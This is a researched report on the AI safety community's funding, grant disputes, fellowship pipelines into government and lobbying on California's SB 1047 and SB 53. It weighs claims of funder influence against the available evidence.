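Some of the money in that round came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. The fund had made small grants since 2017, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. It made 100 to 200 a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025. The outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and had published no grants by 1 November. BlueDot Impact now makes far more small grants, but they average only about $7,000.

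### SFF's disputed 2026 round

In its main 2026 round, SFF recommended $63.13 million for 114 organisations, more than twice the top of its estimate. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of this and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million.

Half the money came through the Freedom Track, which directed $31.22 million after SFF had predicted $2 million to $4 million. The Main Track directed $13.49 million. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, says the Freedom Track has three evaluators and the Main Track six, including him, so three people directed more than twice as much money as the other six. The Freedom Track's name is a poor guide to what its evaluators fund. In 2025 they recommended $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom got $1.11 million from all the evaluators together. The funders decide how far to trust each evaluator, so a round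 with twelve evaluators can depend mainly on a few of them.

Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that administers SFF's grants, can refuse to handle a grant that an evaluator wants to make. On 9 September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged confusion, delayed decisions and "backlash from some Evaluators" in the round, and said the company had not gone ahead with some applications that evaluators had recommended. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* had promised results in September, and they came out on the 30th.

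The company says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. It also will not recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Few people would object to the rule on violence, but the rule on public discussion is much vaguer. Someone who disagrees with a campaigner's warning that AI companies may kill everyone could easily decide that she has broken it.

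To help with such decisions, the company asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Early messages to evaluators and Speculators described this Advisory Organizations Panel as able to approve or veto grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), that description was a mistake and the panel's opinions are not binding. But the company did use them in deciding which grants to refuse, so the panel could influence decisions without a formal veto.

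Only four members have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of them had received recommendations from SFF in 2025. Only the company's staff and the funders see members' individual answers. This confidentiality helps members speak frankly, but it also means an applicant may lose a grant partly because of a rival and never find out.

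On 3 October SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose work it had also supported in 2025. It cited public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It is not clear whether the rule on violence was the reason. Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders will not pay the rest.

These refusals work against the purpose of the S-process, which is to let a single enthusiastic evaluator win a grant for a project. The company can block that grant with one objection. There is a good argument for having both powers, since an evaluator who loves a project may overlook the harm it could do to other people. The problem in 2026 was that evaluators did not know who could refuse grants until the round was well under way.

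### What gets turned down

Open calls for small grants reject nearly all applicants. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed at Manifund, distributed $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, or about 6%. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, funded 8 of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

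For larger grants, there is some evidence about near misses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a simulation of how the fund's evaluators would have distributed another $5 million or $15 million. Most of the extra money would have gone to groups that had already been awarded some. METR, for example, would have received $1.21 million of the extra $15 million, on top of its original $548,000. This fits the experience of Mowshowitz, who struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 but by 2025 found more good ones than the fund could support.

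The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI does not appear among SFF's published recommendations for 2025, but it would have received $360,000 if SFF had distributed another $5 million. The Future of Life Institute did fund the association, and its list of 2025 grants includes $1.95 million for it.

It is much harder to learn which ideas funders dislike. When staff look for grantees themselves, the groups they never contact don't show up as rejections. Mowshowitz publishes long lists of charities he recommends and leaves out those he thinks are poor choices, perhaps to spare them embarrassment, so outsiders cannot tell which groups he considered and rejected.

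### Whether funders make the field cautious

If a few people control most of the money, researchers have reason to agree with them, or at least to avoid annoying them. Mowshowitz says that repeatedly having to justify one's work to funders has a "severe warping effect", because people choose projects that are easy to explain. By contrast, he says, anonymous donors support his own writing with essentially no conditions. His account is believable, but it is one man's view. The public record probably understates the problem, because people who keep quiet to protect a grant have good reason not to admit it.

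Wentworth's case is stronger evidence, because it shows that a researcher can lose funding over public statements after a panel has approved his work. It does not show that funders punish ordinary disagreement about AI. SFF probably does not require its grantees to share a single opinion, since in 2025 they included both MIRI, which calls for an international halt to work towards superintelligence, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank interested in technology.

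Defenders can also point to the growing number of funders, which gives a group that has offended one of them more chances to get money elsewhere. No single donor dominates the Astralis Foundation's pool, and in September 2026 Jan Beckers committed €50 million to his own fund, to be spent over three to seven years.

The newer funds, however, share some people with SFF and with each other. Five of the fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons, including Habryka, Soares, Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky, are also on SFF's public list of Speculators. Two of the five were SFF evaluators in 2025. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, is another of the fifteen. An applicant rejected by SFF may therefore meet some of the same people at Lightcone, although a different mix of evaluators could decide differently.

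Austin Chen, who founded Manifund and knows the field's funders well, guesses in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that the wealth of two of them, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, depends heavily on the value of AI companies. If he is right, a crash in AI shares would hurt SFF, Lightcone and Coefficient at the same time, however many evaluators they employ.

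## Training people and placing them in government

The AI safety network trains newcomers through courses, mentored research and paid fellowships, and some go on to work in the US Congress, federal agencies or the think tanks that advise them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that runs the network's best-known policy fellowship, has placed more than 80 people since 2022. Journalists have confirmed that some fellows reached influential offices, but there is much less evidence that they changed any decisions.

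### From a first course to a job

A software engineer who has started to worry about AI might first learn about the field from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in Oxford in 2011. It is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. It publishes career guides, a podcast and a job board, and gives some people individual advice, all for free. For years it covered many causes, but in 2025 it decided to concentrate on advanced AI.

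Maya could then take a free online course from BlueDot Impact, in which small groups discuss set readings with a facilitator. If she wanted to leave her job, she could apply to BlueDot for a career transition grant. These grants usually start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000, according to Manifund. Applying takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes 12 days on average.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. BlueDot had made 27 grants of any kind before 2026. By 1 November it had made 1,276, worth $9.15 million. BlueDot introduces many newcomers to the field, and it now also helps decide which of them can afford to stay.

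The usual next step is a mentored research programme. MATS, based in Berkeley, pairs people with experienced researchers for about three months and pays them a stipend. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a similar programme for policy. From June to August, its fellows in Washington each worked on a research project with expert guidance, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). Maya would leave such a programme with a piece of work to show employers and a mentor who could recommend her. The recommendation may help her more, because the field is small and relies heavily on reputation.

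She could now apply to a research group, a think tank, a government office or the safety team of an AI company. If she chose policy, Horizon's Career Accelerator would give her nine months of part-time online support, including a personal mentor, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The programme started in April 2025. Its second cohort had 45 participants, and by early 2026 Horizon had approved 15 career grants of up to $100,000 each. Horizon hopes to take 100 to 150 people a year, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

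Some people enter Washington policy work without going through a training or placement programme. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes two founders of AI policy groups who started out organising effective altruist student groups. Daniel Colson had co-directed a project to create an effective altruist group at every college, and Eric Gastfriend had co-founded Harvard's. Both became entrepreneurs. In 2023 Colson launched the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, and Gastfriend was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself.

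### What the training achieves

Almost all the published results come from the programmes themselves, and many measure the programmes' size rather than what becomes of their students. For example, BlueDot has raised $71 million, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year, according to Manifund. It is also building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people.

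The figures that come closer to measuring results also need careful interpretation. People who attended BlueDot's Incubator Week, a five-day event for founders, have raised more than $10 million in outside funding. But BlueDot introduces some of the founders it supports to Coefficient and Longview, so part of this money may come from funders who already trust its judgment. MATS reports that most of its alumni work in AI safety, but it selects people who want to do so, and some would have found such work without MATS.

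*2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advertisement on an effective altruist opportunities board, claims that Horizon finds a placement for 100% of its fellows. That is less impressive than it sounds, because offices that accept a fellow get an expert without paying the salary.

A better test would compare people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one, and see how their careers differed a few years later. Even that would not show whether their work made AI safer.

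Training can also become an end in itself. *Why field builders need more skin in the game*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the tempting idea that a person who recruits two others like herself has doubled her impact. If everyone focused on recruiting for this reason, nobody would be left to do the research.

### The culture that recruits join

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, began studying the field with four colleagues at Princeton in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was funding it heavily. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

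The researchers started with the FTX Future Fund's grants and asked who was doing this work. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy, and that they read the same few books by Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Much of their research appeared on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it.

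This account explains how people can come to agree without anyone telling them what to think. A student might learn about AI risk from a reading group, get career advice from people who read the same books and then take a job that the same donors fund. She may never meet a well-informed person who disagrees with her, and so may be more confident than the evidence justifies.

The study describes practices in depth but does not measure how common any opinion is. It started from one effective altruist donor's grants, which probably drew attention to the people closest to effective altruism. By design, it does not examine rival communities in depth, so it cannot show that AI safety is more insular than, say, AI ethics, and insularity would not prove the field wrong about the danger.

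The study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of First Monday. Jenna Burrell, who edited the issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the contributors reviewed each other's papers. Metcalf called the process supportive and said that earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of power in several of the papers. Critics who review each other run the same risk of insularity that Ahmed's team finds in AI safety, though Metcalf may be right about the earlier reviewers. Ahmed is openly critical of AI safety and considers the fears behind it speculative.

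People in the field also appear to disagree more than outsiders think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, reports more disagreement than the interviewer had expected. The sample is small, and the two findings are compatible, because people who share books, funders and vocabulary can still disagree about what to do.

One remedy is to make the work easier for outsiders to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats Ahmed's findings as a warning about intellectual monoculture and proposes that researchers publish their materials and document how they tested their claims. This would help with technical research, but less with policy advice, which is often given in private meetings.

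### Funding the think tanks

Open Philanthropy funded policy experts long before it funded congressional fellows. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the centre opened in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021, according to Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to the Biden White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security. He then became head of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants.

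CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy and would hardly have existed without it. RAND had many other clients, so Open Philanthropy's grants could affect what it studied but not whether it survived. Both organisations told Politico that donors do not control their conclusions. RAND's spokesman cited strict rules against influence by funders, and CSET's spokeswoman said the centre chooses its own projects and recommendations.

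These answers may well be true, but they address only part of the concern. A donor can affect what a think tank produces by choosing which one to fund and who spends the money. If the director already shares the donor's worries, the donor doesn't need to interfere with the reports.

Some grants also reach think tanks indirectly. Open Philanthropy gave $2.7 million to Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to effective altruism, to study AI governance. Rethink Priorities then funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began publishing in September 2023, according to Matsakis. A congressional aide who read one of the institute's papers might not know where its money came from.

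### How a Horizon fellowship works

Horizon's founders began the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Horizon now runs it independently. Fellows first do ten weeks of part-time online training in how policy works, then go through a matching period to find an office and start full-time work there. The 2026 cohort trained from January to March and went through matching and placement by the summer, according to Opportunity Desk.

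Fellows are funded for one or two years and earn from $78,000 to $190,000 or more, depending on experience, according to Rutgers. Politico explains that the 1970 Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay people who work in the government. Offices therefore get expertise they could not otherwise afford, and the nonprofit chooses who is available.

TechCongress, which predates Horizon, has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices in about 11 years. Travis Moore founded it after six years as a congressional aide and modelled it on a fellowship that brings health professionals to Congress, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Horizon has worked faster and had placed its 80-odd fellows in about four years, according to another job notice, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, although they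 include people in think tanks and federal agencies as well as Congress.

Horizon would not tell Politico in 2023 what share of its money came from Open Philanthropy, but tax filings now give a partial answer. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, they record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million (39%) from Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures. Another $14 million came through National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both host donor-advised funds, and the filings do not show whose money it was, so the couple's share could be higher than 39%.

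Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Judging by the filings, that figure is probably too high for Congress alone, unless other nonprofits were spending a lot on similar fellowships. Horizon's recorded grants averaged about $10 million a year, but that money also had to cover its other placements, training and staff.

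### Politico's investigation

Politico published its investigation in October 2023, while the Senate was considering how to regulate AI. It found that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Politico also found current or former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on two congressional committees important to AI policy.

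Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, wrote a detailed licensing proposal and, by his own account, shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In an April 2023 email, he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was not final.

Critics quoted by Politico drew broader conclusions from these facts. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress to write the rules. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, saw an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy. Others feared that the fellows would distract Congress from harms that AI was already causing.

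Stretton's charge goes further than the evidence. A nonprofit paid the fellows. Its main known donor had financial ties to AI companies, but Politico did not show that any company chose a fellow or told one what to do. Skaggs's demand for full disclosure is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Horizon published fellows' biographies on its website, so "hide" is too strong a word, but it was much less open about its funding.

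Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or send them to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even in the first year. He called the idea that money motivated the funders or their grantees "misguided".

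In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. This is weak evidence of a test of belief, but such a test may not be needed to select people who share Open Philanthropy's interest. When an effective altruist board advertises the fellowship under "global catastrophic risks", as it did for the 2026 cohort, many applicants will already care about them.

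Zwetsloot's best argument was that Congress needs the help. He said he would prefer permanent expert staff, who would make fellowships like his unnecessary. Until then, an office that turns down a fellow may not find a neutral expert instead. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes how company-sponsored briefings fill the gap. A fellow may be better than those briefings if the office knows the fellow's outlook and funder.

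### The programmes since 2023

The fellowship kept growing after the investigation. Horizon took applications for its 2027 cohort until 30 August 2026 (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026). Other organisations have started or expanded similar programmes. For example, the latest AI safety policy fellows at the Federation of American Scientists are working on how the government should evaluate AI models before using them (Federation of American Scientists, *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, 2026).

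Horizon has also built ties with conservatives. It runs a workshop on AI and security with the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. Some former participants have joined the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and others have entered Horizon's own programmes, according to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Samuel Hammond, who directs the foundation's AI policy work, told Transformer that Congress is short of technical talent and that the shortage is worse on the right.

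These ties may matter more now that the Trump administration is attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). A Republican office might hesitate to accept a fellow from a programme that began with Open Philanthropy's money, but a recommendation from a conservative think tank could reassure it. Such recommendations also make the network's part in training policy staff harder to see, because an aide may come to an office through an organisation that few people associate with AI safety.

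### The British taskforce

In Britain, people worried about extinction from AI got closer to power, and faster. In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a new £100 million AI taskforce, later named the Frontier AI Taskforce. Two months earlier he had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race towards what he called God-like AI. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had publicly warned of extinction, and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The taskforce also brought in the evaluation group now called METR.

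The appointments indicate that people who took the risk of extinction from AI seriously held several of the main posts. Politico went further in 2023, claiming that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but its article named no British officials and gave no count. The advisory board also included senior officials from intelligence and national security, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, himself wanted to make Britain a leader in AI safety.

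That November, Sunak's government held a summit at Bletchley Park. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, helped to organise it as the prime minister's representative. The 28 participating countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one.

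This is better evidence of influence than the American placements. Hogarth led the taskforce and could decide whom it hired and what it tested, whereas a Senate fellow can only advise. But Sunak decided to create the taskforce before he appointed Hogarth, so the appointment cannot explain that decision.

The institute continued after the change of government in 2024. In February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. It still supports alignment research through its Alignment Project, which, according to Manifund, has over £27 million from backers including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The people who set up the institute have also kept their links to the network. In October 2026 Entrepreneurs First, the company Clifford co-founded, announced a programme with BlueDot for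 people who want to start AI safety organisations.

### Whether placed staff change decisions

A fellow can change a decision only if her office gives her work on the subject, she recommends something her colleagues would not have recommended anyway, and her boss accepts the recommendation. A bill also needs the support of many other legislators. The offices that Politico contacted in 2023 described very different roles for their fellows.

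| Office | What it told Politico about its fellow |
|---|---|
| Senator Heinrich | Contributes to AI work, always under senior staff |
| Senator Young | Specialises in biosecurity, with limited involvement in AI policy |
| Senator Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing |
| Senator Rounds | Did not reply |
| House Science Committee | Works on the committee's AI priorities under its policy staff |
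| Senate Commerce Committee | Worked mainly on a law about computer chips and science; now a permanent employee |

Senators have reason to play down outsiders' influence, so these answers may understate it. Open Philanthropy had said that fellows would help to draft legislation, and photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 show at least two fellows in the room. But fellows can attend meetings and draft legislation without changing their senators' views.

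Expertise also counts for less in Congress than newcomers expect. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow who had hoped to work on consumer protection, ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. She told Roll Call that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority matter more there than good ideas. A fellow in the right office can still contribute to substantial work, as Houed did when she helped write an antitrust report on digital markets.

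The campaign for licensing shows how hard it is to turn this kind of influence into law. By late 2023 Alstott had circulated his proposal and Matheny had recommended licensing to a House committee. Blumenthal, who also wanted licensing, had a Horizon fellow on his staff, but Congress did not pass it. In September 2023 Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", though his wording suggests he was already afraid. The network probably helped make licensing a serious subject in Washington, which is a much weaker form of influence than deciding the law.

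Placement may have more effect over a whole career. *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Schneider's conversation with Zwetsloot and Kumar Garg, who advises science donors, compares the persistence that policy work requires to water on stone. Moore says two-thirds of TechCongress fellows move into public service or nonprofits afterwards. A fellow who spends a year answering phones and summarising bills may run a committee's AI work a decade later. Matheny went from founding CSET to leading RAND in only about three years, working at the White House in between.

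## Lobbying for laws

California's SB 1047 would have made AI companies take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue those that failed to. AI safety groups sponsored the bill, legislators weakened it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that mainly makes companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York has since adopted a similar law. Congress has not, and the main dispute there is whether federal law should override state laws.

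### From a proposal to a bill

An advocacy group usually starts with a rough proposal, such as outside audits of the most powerful models. The group turns this into draft wording or a list of provisions, then looks for a legislator to introduce it. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its "author", and an outside group promoting it can be its official "sponsor". In Congress, the "sponsor" is the legislator who introduces the bill.

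A sponsor answers technical questions, finds witnesses for hearings and collects letters of support, work that a legislator's small staff cannot easily do. Letters from unions or parents' groups are especially useful because they show that a bill has support beyond the people who thought of it. Committee staff then publish an analysis that lists supporters and opponents. These lists can exaggerate a bill's support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 56 supporters, but they include the youth group Encode under three names and the Center for AI Policy, which had already run out of money.

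Both sides also use polls to persuade legislators that voters agree with them, and the wording can decide the result. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of SB 1047 relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, opponents released a poll with a heavily slanted question. People from both sides then agreed on a fairer wording, and Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

Most of the bargaining is over amendments. Opponents who cannot stop a bill try to narrow it, and its author gives up some provisions to win votes or turn a critic into a supporter. The biggest changes often come late. Wiener made SB 53's last major amendments six days before a committee hearing, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

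### The main groups

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research charity in San Francisco. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said the charity set it up because policymakers, including the state senator Scott Wiener, wanted a body that could work directly on policy. Dean Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* quotes Calvin and puts Open Philanthropy's grants to the charity at nearly $10 million. The fund sponsored SB 1047 and later turned to the security of advanced chips, including ways to verify their location.

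The Center for AI Policy asked Congress to require permits for high-risk AI, make companies liable for severe harms, and give regulators the power to pause projects in an emergency. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides in two years and got edits into three draft bills.

The center closed in 2025 for lack of money. It had hired too quickly, and two members of the founding team left early after disagreements about its direction. Former staff also blame grantmakers for preferring research to advocacy. One rough estimate supports them, putting direct advocacy at less than 3% of AI safety funding. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) backed the center more than once and Open Philanthropy supported another lobby group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

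Eric Gastfriend at first funded Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and the group later received a large contribution from Good Ventures. It lobbies on harms that AI already causes and on potential catastrophes, particularly the use of AI to make biological weapons.

Teenagers founded Encode, originally called Encode Justice, to give young people a say in AI policy. It has grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SFF, and it sponsored both California bills. The Secure AI Project, which focuses on state legislatures, sponsored SB 53 and worked closely with the people who wrote New York's law.

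ControlAI, based in London, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, but Britain has not passed such rules.

### How much they spend

The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety both registered their first federal lobbyists in late 2023. Each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year, according to *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. OpenAI disclosed $260,000 for all of 2023 and Anthropic $280,000. If the two nonprofits had kept up that pace for a year, each would have spent more than either company.

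Meta, a larger company, disclosed about $19 million in lobbying spending for 2023, although this covered all its lobbying, not just AI. The younger companies also raised their spending quickly, with OpenAI disclosing $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000 in 2024.

Federal lobbying totals leave out lobbying of state governments in California and New York, which have passed the most important American laws on AI catastrophes. They also leave out research and fellowships, which the AI safety network funds heavily, and much of what companies do through trade associations.

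### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, became interested in AI safety in 2023 at a series of discussions with researchers and founders. That September he introduced SB 294. His office called it an "intent bill", meaning that it set out a plan and could not yet go through the normal process. The bill proposed safety tests for the most advanced models, liability for foreseeable harms and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. These ideas became SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group.

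Ball, who opposed the bill, claims that the Center for AI Safety drafted it "in all but name", but he produces no draft to prove this. Astral Codex Ten, which supported it, also says that many of the bill's details came from the three sponsors, and credits the progressive group with CalCompute. Since a critic and a supporter agree that the sponsors contributed, they probably shaped the original text. An early draft from one of them, or Wiener's account of who wrote what, would show how much.

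By June the bill covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The plan would have to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed such a risk. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee the system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) rejected the charge that this was a licensing regime and called the duties "the bare minimum".

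Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator opposed it, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng told KQED that startups would have to pay lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

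Anthropic offered to support the bill in exchange for changes. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) proposed that companies write their own safety plans without the state dictating the contents. The proposal would let the state act before any harm occurred only if a company had no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it, or if catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened, a company whose poor plan had contributed to it would share the liability.

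On 15 August Wiener agreed to a long list of amendments, which Calvin sets out in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares some of the main provisions, with SB 53 in the last column.

| Provision | SB 1047, June 2024 | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New division to enforce the rules | Yes | No | No, but an existing agency takes over its main duties | No |
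| Uniform prices for computing and AI models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checks on large cloud customers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audits | Yes, from 2028 | Not mentioned | Yes | No |

Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use. As Anthropic had suggested, the quality of a company's safety plan would help show whether it had taken such care.

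The evidence of influence is stronger for Anthropic than for any of the nonprofits. Its requests were public, the changes followed within a month, and Wiener told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others". Startups and larger companies had raised some of the same concerns, such as objections to the pricing rule. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and its own version, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs.

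Among other opponents, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

Astral Codex Ten rejects this explanation because almost nobody in the debate had wanted stricter rules for small models. It suggests that Newsom was repaying wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help him survive a recall vote in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. This is possible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Newsom had also heard objections from large employers, academics and senior members of his own party, including Nancy Pelosi, and any of these might have been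 enough to persuade him.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to recommend a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out its recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53.

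SB 53 was a much narrower bill than SB 1047 from the start, and Wiener narrowed it further to satisfy opponents:

- He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- He limited the strictest duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
- He cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- He removed whistleblower protection for contractors, which left outside testers without it.
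- He let companies send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state confidentially, with no duty to publish them.

Dropping the audits went against the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. SB 53 also bases its rules on a developer's size, which the group had cautioned against.

Business groups did not get all they wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They also argued that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

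Anthropic supported SB 53 and told the committee that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and its main competitors already did. It added that without such a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety work and disclosures. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline and its exclusion of contractors match Anthropic's 2024 requests. This is consistent with Anthropic having influenced the bill, but it does not show who persuaded Wiener, because other companies had reason to want the same provisions.

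SB 53 has no equivalent of an important rule Anthropic had proposed, under which a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan was inadequate. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The AI safety groups had won a law that lets the public see more of what companies do about catastrophic risks, but companies still decide how much risk is acceptable.

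### New York and the European Union

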